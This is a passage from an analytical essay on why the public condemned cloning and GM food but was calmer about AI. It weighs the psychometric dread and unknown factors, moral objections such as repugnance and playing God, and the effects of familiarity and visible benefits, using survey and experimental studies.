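Hussain and colleagues found that the nine scales explained 81.8% of the variance in the real average risk ratings. They tested this by repeatedly fitting a statistical model to nine tenths of the items and using it to predict the ratings of the remaining tenth. The scales capture most of what makes one thing seem riskier than another. The figure rose to 91.0% when the researchers added data on the words that people associate with each item, partly because those words captured emotional tone that the scales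 had missed.

The two classic factors, dread and the unknown, only partly reappeared. The first component (the equivalent of a factor) looked like dread and correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second was hardly more important than the third, fourth or fifth, and it wasn't a clean measure of the unknown. Ratings of how new or little known a risk was tracked the first component at least as closely as the second. The two-axis map may therefore be partly a product of the shorter lists of hazards in earlier studies.

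Even a figure as high as 81.8% shows only that dread predicts perceived risk, not that it causes it. Rating something as fatal and dreadful is already close to rating it as risky, and people may dread a technology because they have decided that it is dangerous.

### Risk and benefit in judgements of AI

The nine scales leave out benefits. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) added them in a survey of 1,100 German adults. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative they felt overall. The results are given on a scale from −100 to +100.

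On average, perceived risk was high (+35), perceived benefit was close to neutral (−5), and the overall judgement was negative (−20). People saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (+68), AI supervising their private lives (+67) and AI determining warfare (+66). Their feelings about a development had no clear relation to how likely they thought it was.

Risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the differences in overall judgement between the 71 statements. Leaving out a small term that was not statistically significant, the fitted equation is:

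overall judgement = 1 − 0.49 × risk + 0.67 × benefit

A point of perceived benefit therefore counted for more than a point of perceived risk. But at the average scores, risk takes about 17 points off the overall judgement and benefit only about 3.5. Germans felt negative about these uses of AI mostly because they thought them risky, although they would have accepted considerable risk in a use they thought very beneficial.

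People can also dislike a use of AI without dreading it, which a theory based on dread would not explain. Participants considered it fairly safe for AI to create valuable works of art (−11 for risk) but thought it useless (−38 for benefit). The equation gives AI art an overall score of about −19, almost the same as the average for all 71 statements.

The link between benefit and overall judgement is probably weaker than these results suggest, because "useful" and "positive" are similar words and each participant rated them one after the other. The exact weights are also uncertain. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic experts on AI, using the same 71 statements. The public gave risk half the weight of benefit, a lower ratio than in the first study, though benefit counted for more than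 risk in both.

The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. They also gave risk only a third as much weight as benefit. So even if the public accepted the experts' estimates of both, the two groups would still judge some uses of AI differently. This may be partly because people who have built a career on AI have more to gain from it.

### Do averages flatter the model?

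Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, is the most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he estimates that it explains only about 20% of the variance in individual people's answers. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* attributes the higher figures in other studies to "a statistical illusion" that comes from analysing averages.

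Both the high figures and the low one can be correct, because the high figures come from averaged ratings, and averaging removes the disagreement between people. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in people's risk ratings comes from differences between hazards, and three quarters from people disagreeing about the same hazard. A model that explains 82% of the differences between the hazards' averages will then explain 0.82 × 0.25, or about 20%, of the total variation.

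Slovic and colleagues had already examined the problem with data from 95 people. Across the 30 hazards, average ratings of dread correlated at 0.68 with average ratings of risk. They then took one hazard at a time and checked whether the people who dreaded it most also thought it riskiest. The average correlation fell to 0.19, which means the share of variance in risk ratings explained by dread fell from 46% to less than 4%. The correlation between risk ratings and ratings of how fatal an accident would be also fell, from 0.71 to 0.26.

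They had reasonable explanations for some of the fall. Careless answers and different ways of using a seven-point scale cancel out in an average but not in one person's ratings. And if everybody dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some people consider it riskier than others do. In an earlier study, Gardner and colleagues (1982) deliberately recruited people likely to disagree about nuclear power, from Sierra Club members to nuclear engineers, and found many of the usual relationships among the 367 respondents.

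A later reply, *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), accepts that averaging inflates the relationships. But it points out that most studies that stopped averaging had also changed the question, from why hazards differ to why people differ, so it was unclear which change had made the model look weak.

The reply is a good one for comparing cloning with AI, because why Americans as a whole condemned one technology and not the other is a question about averages. Sjöberg's objection would matter much more for explaining why one neighbour fears AI and another doesn't.

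Sjöberg's other objection is more damaging here: the scales leave out the belief that a technology tampers with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) examined how people perceived the risk of nuclear waste and of a nuclear disaster like Chernobyl. In both studies, this belief predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional scales did. When Sjöberg put them all into one equation, the traditional scales lost most or all of their predictive power.

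If that holds for biotechnology, dread may partly result from a feeling that something is unnatural. A 2021 Pew survey fits this idea, since far more Americans saw meddling with nature in brain implants than in AI-powered exoskeletons. But both of Sjöberg's studies concerned nuclear hazards, and each seems to have compared different people's views of a single hazard, so they do not prove that perceived tampering with nature explains why one technology alarms the public more than another. People who already dislike a technology may also be quick to agree that it tampers with nature.

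Defenders of the paradigm can answer much of this criticism, because the paradigm is a method and researchers can add scales to it. Slovic and colleagues themselves warned that choosing the scales in advance is a weakness if the list leaves out something important. Sjöberg took this approach in *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception*, where a model that included tampering with nature, trust and general attitudes explained the perceived risks of nuclear power and X-rays well. But adding a scale for tampering with nature changes the theory, because whether something is unnatural is arguably a moral question, and a model that needs this scale is no longer only about fear of catastrophe and the unknown.

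Unfamiliarity has the weakest support. Sjöberg concluded from several decades of research that novelty matters little in risk perception, and the paradigm's own data mostly support this. Across the 30 hazards rated by 95 people, familiarity correlated at only 0.05 with perceived risk. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people judged hazards higher on the unknown factor to be *less* risky, an effect as large as that of dread in the opposite direction.

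Their results are not entirely consistent, since newer hazards did seem riskier when the other eight scales were held constant. With only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, such estimates are unreliable. The list was also a poor test of novelty, because hardly anything on it was new by 2013.

The same study casts some doubt on the link between perceived risk and the demand for safety. In 1978, people wanted the largest reductions in risk for the hazards they considered riskiest, with correlations of about 0.7. In 2013, the correlations were 0.25 or lower. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of all 30 items but, on average, considered the risk acceptable as it was. The sample was small and quite different from the earlier League of Women Voters sample, so the link may not have disappeared, but it is evidently less dependable than the early studies suggested.

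### Why AI caused less alarm than cloning

In Pew's international survey around 2020, people were far more favourable to AI than to animal cloning, even though AI was new and some experts had long warned that it could be catastrophic. This difference needs explaining if dread and unfamiliarity drive alarm.

The best defence of this view is that people respond to the technology they picture when they think of AI. Before ChatGPT, most people who had knowingly used AI had used a voice assistant or something similar that inspired little dread. Concern among Americans then jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release, as chatbots spread and the news carried many warnings of disaster. Dread could explain both the early calm and the jump, but unfamiliarity cannot explain the jump, because AI was becoming more familiar at the time. The defence is plausible, but if researchers can decide afterwards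 what people were picturing, it can fit almost any level of alarm about AI.

Cloning is harder for this view to explain. It looks like a moderate hazard on the nine scales, yet the great majority of Americans have condemned it for decades. A defender could reply that people did see some danger, since most Americans in 1997 expected human cloning to be bad for humanity, and that cloning would presumably score higher on danger to future generations, which is included in the longer list of 18 scales. But the psychometric studies asked about the risk of death, and nobody has explained how human cloning would kill large numbers of people.

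The trend in public opinion doesn't support the theory either. Human cloning is arguably as unfamiliar as ever, but animal cloning has become more familiar, and decades of it without any disaster have not made Americans more accepting of it.

The theory fits GM food much better, because GM food has the features the scales were built to measure. People sometimes eat it without knowing, any harm would be delayed and hard to observe, and survey respondents worry mainly that it is unsafe.

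The view that dread and unfamiliarity drive alarm doesn't fit public opinion on embryo gene editing well. In Pew's 2018 survey, most Americans accepted editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease but rejected editing them to raise its intelligence. Both uses involve the same new and poorly understood technique, and neither could kill many people at once. Although the greater benefit of treating disease could explain why people accept it, dread and unfamiliarity can't easily explain why so many reject editing for intelligence.

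## The view that cloning breaks a moral rule and AI does not

Perhaps most people who call human cloning morally wrong object to the act itself, much as they object to incest, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Cloning and heritable gene editing interfere with how people come into the world, who their relatives are and what their bodies are like. Many people see these things as part of a natural order that humans should leave alone. Software has no body, birth or family, so building a chatbot breaks no rule of this kind. A chatbot may give bad advice or put someone out of work, but people usually weigh such harms against the benefits.

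Kinship is one thing cloning would disturb. A woman who gave birth to her own clone would be the child's mother, but genetically the two would be twins, and the child's genetic parents would be the woman's own mother and father.

The moral explanation can account for the near-universal condemnation of cloning, which dread and unfamiliarity could not, because people can think something is wrong without expecting it to kill many people. It fits heritable gene editing less well. If most Americans thought changing an embryo's genes was wrong in itself, they would reject it even for treating a serious disease, and they don't. A defender could plausibly say that the rule allows editing to heal children but not to design them, but that would mean people object to some uses of heritable editing and not to the technique itself.

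### Leon Kass's argument from repugnance

Leon Kass, an American bioethicist who later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, made the best-known moral case against cloning in a 1997 essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. Kass argued that cloning repels people because they "intuit and feel, immediately and without argument" that it violates things they are right to value, not because it is strange or new. He compared it with eating human flesh and with father-daughter incest, even when both consent. In his view, hardly anyone can fully explain why these are wrong, but nobody concludes from this that they are acceptable. Objecting to incest only because of the genetic risk to any children seems, on this view, to leave out the main reason it is wrong.

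Kass also gave reasons, since he accepted that revulsion is not an argument. He thought the first attempts at cloning would be unethical experiments on the children, but most of his objections would apply even if cloning were safe. He thought a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of a life that someone else had already lived, and that parents who chose a child's whole genetic makeup would turn having children into a form of manufacture.

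Repugnance is hard to trust because it has also led people to condemn things that harm nobody. Many white Americans once felt it about marriages between black and white people, and many people have felt it about gay couples. Their revulsion was as immediate as the kind Kass describes, and they were often equally sure that what they condemned was unnatural.

Kass anticipated this, conceding that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though not always for the better. He claimed only that repugnance expresses deep wisdom in crucial cases, and that anyone who dismisses a widespread repugnance as superstition must justify doing so.

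This answer is not very convincing, because it doesn't explain how to recognise a crucial case. People who opposed interracial marriage would have said that theirs was one. The only way to separate wise repugnance from prejudice is to look for independent reasons, and then the objection rests mostly on those reasons. But Kass could be wrong about the ethics of cloning and still be right about why the public condemns it. That depends on whether most people feel the repugnance he describes.

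### What people feel about cloning

In *How We Feel about Human Cloning* (2016), the philosopher Joshua May asked Americans how they felt about human reproductive cloning. Most did not report disgust. About a third picked it from a list, and fewer mentioned it before they saw the list. Disgust was the third most common negative feeling. The most common negative feeling was anxiety, and the most common positive one was curiosity.

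Some of that third may not have felt disgust in the ordinary sense. May points out that people also use the word to express disapproval. When the novelist Philip Pullman called a ban on sending books to prisoners "disgusting", he presumably meant that it was wrong rather than that it made him feel sick.

If only about a third of Americans feel disgusted by cloning, most of the large majority who condemn it must do so without disgust. Kass was therefore probably wrong about disgust, but people can believe that something is wrong in itself without feeling disgusted by it.

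May suggests that people are anxious and curious about cloning because it seems novel and unpredictable, which would support the view that dread and unfamiliarity drive alarm. The data also fit a moral explanation, since people can be anxious that someone will do something wrong. May calls this an initial dataset, and a useful next step would be to ask a larger sample what exactly they are anxious about.

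### Playing God and tampering with nature

People who accuse scientists of "playing God" are making an objection similar to Kass's, though they need not be religious. In *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, Waytz and Young (2019) report seven studies of this objection, all with Americans recruited online. In the first, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, including human cloning, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. The second group tended to find a procedure less acceptable the more the first group thought it involved playing God, with a correlation of −0.50. Because the groups were separate, nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. But the estimate is rough because there were only 19 procedures, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.78.

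Waytz and Young wrote a questionnaire that measures how much a person objects to playing God in general, to check whether "playing God" is just another way of saying "wrong". People with high scores wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation, which funds research, but more to the Department of Defense. Their scores made no difference to what they would give most other agencies, so they evidently did not disapprove of everything. Religious belief and politics did not explain why they wanted to cut science funding.

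Waytz and Young tested whether people were worried only about risk. They described an established scientific procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. The 494 participants thought the new procedure involved more playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and was less morally acceptable (5.08 against 5.26), even though it was safer. The differences are tiny, and participants found both procedures fairly acceptable. In a follow-up study on ways of sentencing drug offenders, people found the new practice more acceptable than the old one. Novelty therefore seems to make a practice less acceptable in science, but not in every field.

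Precedent may make these judgements less harsh. In the last study, some participants wrote about a time when they or someone they knew had played God, and others wrote about cooking a meal. Those who wrote about playing God then rated the 19 procedures about 0.2 points more acceptable. Waytz and Young excluded anyone who could not think of an example, which removed far more people from the playing-God groups than from the cooking group. The people who remained may already have been less bothered by playing God, although Waytz and Young checked for this and concluded it did not explain the result.

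A more secular version of the objection is that a technology tampers with nature. Waytz and Young note that people prefer natural products even to chemically identical artificial ones. The two objections overlap but differ. In a pilot study, people thought that airline bosses who conspire to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature, and thought the reverse of drivers whose cars emit carbon monoxide.

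This matters for AI because people could see a machine as playing God even if it has no part in birth and alters no one's body. Waytz and Young asked 365 people about drones that fire missiles autonomously. The more people saw the drones as playing God, the less acceptable they tended to find them, with a correlation of −0.25. The link was stronger for genetically modified organisms (−0.45) and childhood vaccines (−0.43), and people can object to an armed drone simply because it kills. Still, software may be able to break this sort of rule.

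### The dispute over genetically modified food

Psychologists who debate moral opposition to technology have argued most about GM food. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) began the dispute with an online survey of Americans, matched to the population on age, gender and income. Respondents said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether they thought it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits ...". The paper classified opponents who agreed with the second statement as "absolutists". Their stated opposition is consequence-insensitive, meaning that no balance of risks and benefits would change it.

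Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering. Of those opponents, 366 (71%, or 46% of the 803) were consequence-insensitive. Scott et al. adapted the question from research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. For example, many people would forbid the sale of human organs even if a market in them left everyone better off.

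Scott et al. linked this opposition to disgust. Participants read about people eating GM food, such as a tomato with genes added to keep it fresh, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. The average was 5.5 for consequence-insensitive opponents, 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. Anger did not distinguish the two kinds of opponent once the researchers took disgust into account. Consequence-insensitive opponents were also more easily disgusted in general.

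However, when Scott et al. used several factors together to predict support for legal restrictions on GM food, perceived risk was a much stronger predictor than disgust (standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12). Perceived benefits and trust in institutions did not improve the prediction. In a fuller model, people who felt closely connected to nature wanted more restrictions, while religiosity and political orientation made no significant difference. By contrast, religious Americans are much more likely than others to see embryo editing as meddling with nature.

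The same survey gives a reason not to read too much into people's answers that something should be banned whatever the consequences. Scott et al. also asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 72% of respondents said these should be prohibited regardless of the consequences, compared with 46% for GM food. Killing dolphins has an obvious victim and requires no new technology, so people evidently give this answer about many things they strongly disapprove of, including things they think are wrong because they do harm.

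### Disgust or suspicion?

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, argued that Scott et al. had not really measured disgust. In their study, 130 students considered seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or touching a stranger's bloody cut, in two sessions three weeks apart. In one session, they rated how "disgusting" each event was. In the other, which could come first or second, they rated specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, they said how far they agreed with restricting GM food regardless of its benefits and risks.

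Students who found the events more "disgusting" were more likely to want restrictions, with a correlation of 0.25, so the original finding held up. But wanting restrictions had almost no correlation (0.03) with nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, the physical signs of disgust. Its correlation with feeling creeped out, which the students understood as unease about a possible threat, was also 0.25. Royzman and colleagues concluded that people who oppose GM food are wary of it rather than revolted by it.

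A correlation of 0.25 means the tendency to feel creeped out accounts for only about 6% of the differences between these students. Royzman and colleagues also gave them a standard questionnaire on how much purity and sanctity matter to their moral judgements. Scores on it correlated at 0.35 with opposition to GM food, and at 0.46 with opposition to GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research combined. None of the feelings they measured correlated as strongly with opposition, which is good evidence for a moral explanation, even though it comes from a paper about fear.

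Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that the new measures of disgust were theoretically and statistically questionable. They objected to equating disgust with nausea and gagging, especially for events unrelated to eating. They also reported new evidence from people who chose between disgust, anger and fear.

Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, objected that such a short list forces people to report feelings they may not have. They randomly assigned 922 people to one of three ways of reporting how they felt about genetically engineering plants and animals for food.

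| How people answered | Disgust, all respondents | Disgust, consequence-insensitive opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "angry" or "disgusted" | 62.2% | 73.3% |
| Chose from 12 feelings, including "grossed out" | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Wrote down their thoughts and feelings | 1.7% | 4.3% |

When consequence-insensitive opponents had 12 feelings to choose from, 27% chose "suspicious" and 22% "worried". Part of the fall in disgust must be due to the wording, since the longer list replaced "disgusted" with "grossed out" and added similar options such as "creeped out" and "bothered". But the wording of the list cannot explain the written answers, where people could use any word and only one in seven mentioned an emotion. Disgust therefore seems to play a small part in opposition to GM food, as it does in opposition to cloning.

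Cusimano and colleagues also found that 60% of the consequence-insensitive opponents wrote only about harm and risk. People give different reasons for opposing other products, though. *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs?* describes reactions to editing pigs so that their meat doesn't have an unpleasant smell. There, 38% of the opposition included an objection to any genetic modification, usually a moral one. One participant called it "outrageous" to change a living being's genes for the consumer market, while others worried about unknown consequences.

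### Do people mean it when they say "no matter what"?

People who say they would oppose GM food whatever the consequences might not really do so. Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the original data in *No Absolutism Here* and found that perceived risk was the best predictor of support for regulation even among these supposed absolutists. It predicted their views slightly better than those of other opponents (0.56 against 0.41). They compared the survey question to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal "no matter how great the benefits". Nearly everyone would say yes, because they think it does terrible harm and can't imagine any benefits.

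The example is a good one, but it supports both sides. People who would ban child prostitution no matter the consequences believe it is harmful, and they also refuse to trade that harm against anything else. So someone can see harm in GM food and still have a protected value against it. Gray and Schein do show that agreeing with the statement doesn't prove that someone has stopped caring about harm.

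In five studies reported in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2019), Royzman's team found that most people who seemed to be absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. After the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it, almost no one still opposed GM food regardless of its consequences. When the researchers helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

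These results undermine a literal reading of the original survey, but the screening needs some care. Someone who cannot imagine that GM food is safe may be unable to answer a question that assumes it is, but real evidence of safety is also unlikely to persuade them. Researchers have good reason to exclude such respondents when studying what people value, but should keep them when studying how the public will react to a safety study.

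Inbar, one of the original researchers, moved some way towards the critics in a 2022 paper with Waldhof, *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*. In a German sample of 3,025 people, a large majority of opponents of GM crops and a substantial minority of supporters said that risks and benefits were irrelevant to their views. But many of the same people gave answers to further questions that were too flexible to fit an unconditional ban or an unconditional right to grow GM crops. Inbar and Waldhof concluded that these statements express a strong moral belief and should not be taken literally.

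A smaller German survey supports this reading. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, gave 484 opponents three absolutist statements against GM crops and 152 supporters three matching statements in favour. One of the supporters' statements was that GM crops should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. Opponents agreed with 2.29 of their three statements on average, and supporters with 1.42. It is hard to believe that so many supporters would accept any level of risk. Random answers would produce an average of 1.5, and strong supporters agreed with no more statements than moderate ones did. Strong opponents, however, agreed with more statements than moderate opponents did (2.65 against 1.97). Much of the agreement seems careless, but some of the opponents' agreement seems to reflect real conviction.

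In the most recent evidence, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from France, Germany and the United States. It found that 93.1% of French opponents, 87.4% of German opponents and 81.3% of American opponents were consequence-insensitive. These people were less willing than other opponents to eat GM food, more willing to campaign against it, and more likely to say it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it. The survey also included new statements about money, such as "I am offended by the idea of putting a monetary price on allowing this", quoted in the blog post *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025).

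The percentages do not reliably measure how many people no evidence could persuade, because the survey used the same disputed question. The data may also be older than the publication date suggests, since slides from a 2019 talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, contain almost identical results for the same three countries. Still, the question appears to measure more than confusion, because the people who agreed with it differ from other opponents in what they eat, what they want the government to do and whether they would campaign. Most consequence-insensitive opponents probably have a moral objection to GM food but would make exceptions if pressed.

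### What evidence of safety would change

Evidence that cloning is safe should change few minds if people condemn it because it breaks a moral rule, but many if they condemn it because they dread what might go wrong.

GM food is a mixed case. People can dismiss evidence that it is safe because they think safety is irrelevant or because they don't believe the evidence. Disbelief is common. Scott et al. cite a 2015 Pew survey in which 88% of members of a large American scientific association thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. If most opponents would welcome GM food in an imagined world where it was safe, as Royzman's team found, then safety matters to them.

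Even so, arguments about consequences have not worked well on the most committed opponents. In a pilot study by Scott et al., 35% of people were consequence-insensitive when asked before rating ten arguments for GM food, and 29% when asked afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had only 337 people and could easily have missed a fall of ten points. According to the 2019 slides, 15% of consequence-insensitive opponents changed their minds after an argument about safety and 31% after an argument that answered their moral objection, so moral arguments may persuade more of them.

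Opinion on human cloning should be harder to change than opinion on GM food. Many opponents of GM food worry that it will make them ill, so evidence can in principle reassure them. Marion, the invented hospital accountant, condemns cloning although she cannot think of anyone it would hurt, so a trial showing that cloned babies are healthy would not address her objection.

The polls are consistent with this prediction but don't test it properly. Condemnation of human cloning has hardly moved, but there has been no evidence that it is safe, so people have had nothing to react to. Animal cloning is a slightly better test, and Americans have not come to accept that either. In a proper test, a random half of respondents would first read that cloned babies were now as healthy as any others, and then everyone would answer Gallup's question. A drop in condemnation of a few points would support the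 moral explanation, while a drop by half would mean that most people's objection had been about safety.

If the moral explanation is right, most people object to AI because of the harm it might do, not because they think building it is wrong. Convincing evidence of safety should then reduce alarm about AI far more than alarm about cloning, unless opposition to AI has become moral too.

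## The view that everyday use and visible benefits calm people

People may worry less about a technology once they use it and see its benefits. AI reached most people in small, useful steps, such as a phone that gave directions, a website that translated a menu and, later, a chatbot that drafted letters. Most Americans have now used AI tools, whereas human cloning has no known users. Cloning might one day help couples who cannot have a child any other way, but for now people see little benefit to weigh against their worries.

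Visible benefits and familiarity could each calm people without the other. Most people can see the benefit of a heart transplant without having had one, and most eat food preservatives without noticing any benefit. There is fairly good evidence that visible benefits reduce alarm, but weaker evidence that familiarity does, especially for AI.

### How news of a benefit lowers perceived risk

Risk and benefit probably tend to rise together in reality, since governments rarely tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. People's judgements show the opposite pattern. They usually rate vaccines and antibiotics as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes and food additives as risky and not very beneficial. In 1994, the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked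 it did the reverse. The affect heuristic is the idea that people judge both risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling, which is quicker than weighing each separately.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the idea with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. One group had about five seconds for each rating, and the other could take as long as they liked. People with less time to reason should rely more on their feelings.

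For each item, the researchers checked whether the students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. The correlation averaged −0.37 for students under time pressure and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. The groups were too small for the figures on single items to be reliable, but the pattern across items suggests that people can judge risk and benefit fairly separately when they have time to think.

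In the second experiment, about 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology, which covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated it again. One text described the good safety record of nuclear power without mentioning its benefits. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. Texts about large benefits also lowered the average perceived risk of all three technologies.

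The effect was much less dependable for individual students. A text moved the rating it was meant to move in only half of the trials. In 45% of those trials, the other rating moved as predicted, and in 23% it moved the opposite way. Both ratings therefore changed as predicted in fewer than one trial in four.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table shows the average change, on a ten-point scale, in the rating the text did not mention.

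| What the text described | Rating it did not mention | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

The main result held up. Learning that a technology is very useful made people think it less risky, even though they learned nothing about its risks. But warnings about risk had a larger effect than information about benefits, so people who hear about AI's benefits and dangers equally often could still become more negative about it.

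People who learned that a technology has few benefits did not see it as riskier. This is a problem for part of the explanation, because it suggests that seeing no use for cloning isn't what makes people think it is dangerous. A lack of benefits would leave their existing worries in place.

Neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that participants may have reached their answers by reasoning, or may have taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Either way, news of a benefit lowers perceived risk. A more important limitation is that participants gave their second ratings right after reading, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasts.

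### In vitro fertilisation

The usual example of a technology that people got used to is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a uterus. IVF is a good comparison with cloning because it also involves creating an embryo in a laboratory and once attracted similar objections.

Some ethicists opposed IVF before any child had been born from it. Paul Ramsey, a professor of religion at Princeton, wrote in a medical journal in 1972 that it should not be allowed, a view restated in Ramsey's *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), which an American anti-abortion group reissued. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a set of papers for the US government, includes a survey of the ethical literature that ranks twelve issues by how often writers raised them.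 Risk to the resulting child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and whether IVF was natural only ninth. Leon Kass, who later argued against cloning on grounds of repugnance, was among those who thought that early embryos might deserve protection.

Healthy babies could therefore end the most common worry. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Her family received hate mail, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*, and opponents warned of a future in which all babies would be genetically engineered.

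The public was much less hostile. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) describes a Gallup poll of 2,684 Americans from August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. Of those polled, 93% had heard of the baby, 60% favoured the procedure and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 Australian polls that asked the same question over 20 years. The most recent American figures in the table below come from Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*.

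| Date | Country | Question about IVF | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1978 | United States | Favour it because it lets couples have a child, or oppose it as "not natural"? | 60% | 28% |
| July 1981 | Australia | Approve of it for married couples who can't have children? | 77% | – |
| 1982 to 1997 (average) | Australia | Same question | 75% | – |
| 2000 to 2001 (average) | Australia | Same question | 86% | – |
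| 2013 | United States | Is using it morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue? | – | 12% wrong |
| May 2024 | United States | Is it morally acceptable or morally wrong? | 82% | 10% |

Fears about IVF probably faded between 1978 and 2013, but The Conversation bases that conclusion on a poor comparison. It compares the 28% who opposed IVF in 1978 with the 12% who called it morally wrong in 2013. The 1978 question attached a reason to each answer, and none fitted people who opposed IVF because it might harm the baby. In 2013, people could say that IVF was not a moral issue, and 46% did.

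The Australian polls are better evidence because the question stayed the same. Approval of IVF fell in 1982, and Kovacs and colleagues think bad publicity about discarded embryos may have been the cause. But approval in 2000 and 2001 was 11 points higher than its average over the previous two decades, and by then nearly 2% of Australian babies were conceived by IVF. Familiarity may well have raised approval, though Australians could also have become more liberal about family life in general. Approval of donor sperm for lesbian women rose from 7% to 31% between 1993 and 2000, which probably has more to do with attitudes to lesbians than with attitudes to fertility treatment. Approval of paid surrogacy was only 30% in 1993 and had not clearly risen since 1982.

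The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that people who expect the public to get used to cloning and "designer babies" have misread the history of IVF, because the public approved of it from the beginning. The group campaigns against cloning and designer babies, but polls mostly support its claim about IVF. A majority of Americans favoured IVF when only one child was known to have been born through it, so everyday use cannot explain their approval. A visible benefit could, since people had just seen a couple who had been unable to conceive bring home a healthy baby.

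Most people who accept IVF today have probably not had much contact with it either. Pew Research Center's *A third of U.S. adults say they have used fertility treatments* found that 33% of Americans had used fertility treatment or knew someone who had, forty years after the first IVF birth. Far more Americans than that accept IVF. Some people must know IVF families without realising it, but it seems a technology can win broad acceptance while most people only hear about its benefits.

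Those benefits have not removed every moral objection. In 2024, 49% of Americans said destroying frozen embryos left over from IVF was acceptable, while 43% said it was wrong. IVF itself was acceptable to 91% of people who seldom or never attend religious services but to only 63% of those who attend weekly. Even birth control, which is far more familiar than IVF, has lost some acceptance. The share of Americans who call it morally acceptable fell from 90% in 2024 to 83% in 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

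### Would a visible benefit make cloning acceptable?

In a 1998 Yankelovich Partners poll of 1,031 Americans, 33% approved and 63% disapproved of using cloning to give couples in IVF treatment more embryos and so a better chance of conceiving. Only 13% approved of cloning so that parents could have a twin of their child at a later date. If IVF won people over by helping infertile couples, cloning for the same purpose should have been fairly popular too.

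The benefit made a difference, since approval of cloning was 20 points higher for helping infertile couples than for producing a later twin. But approval for helping infertile couples was still 27 points lower than support for IVF in 1978, when Gallup's question mentioned much the same benefit. People evidently objected to something about cloning that a good purpose did not remove, as the moral explanation would predict. The comparison is imperfect because Americans in 1978 had just seen a healthy IVF baby, while in 1998 the only famous clone was a sheep. A healthy cloned child might change some minds.

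Research on embryo testing gives some support to this view. In the study that the Uehiro Oxford Institute described, people's extra unease about testing for traits largely disappeared once they had to pick an embryo. When they made a choice, they could see what a particular child stood to gain or lose, instead of judging the practice in the abstract.

However, the choice was hypothetical, and the participants did not have to ask for the information. Someone could, without contradiction, refuse to test an embryo's expected IQ but use the result if a doctor had already provided it. The study is also about choosing between existing embryos, which most people may find easier to accept than copying a person.

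### Newness and the passage of time

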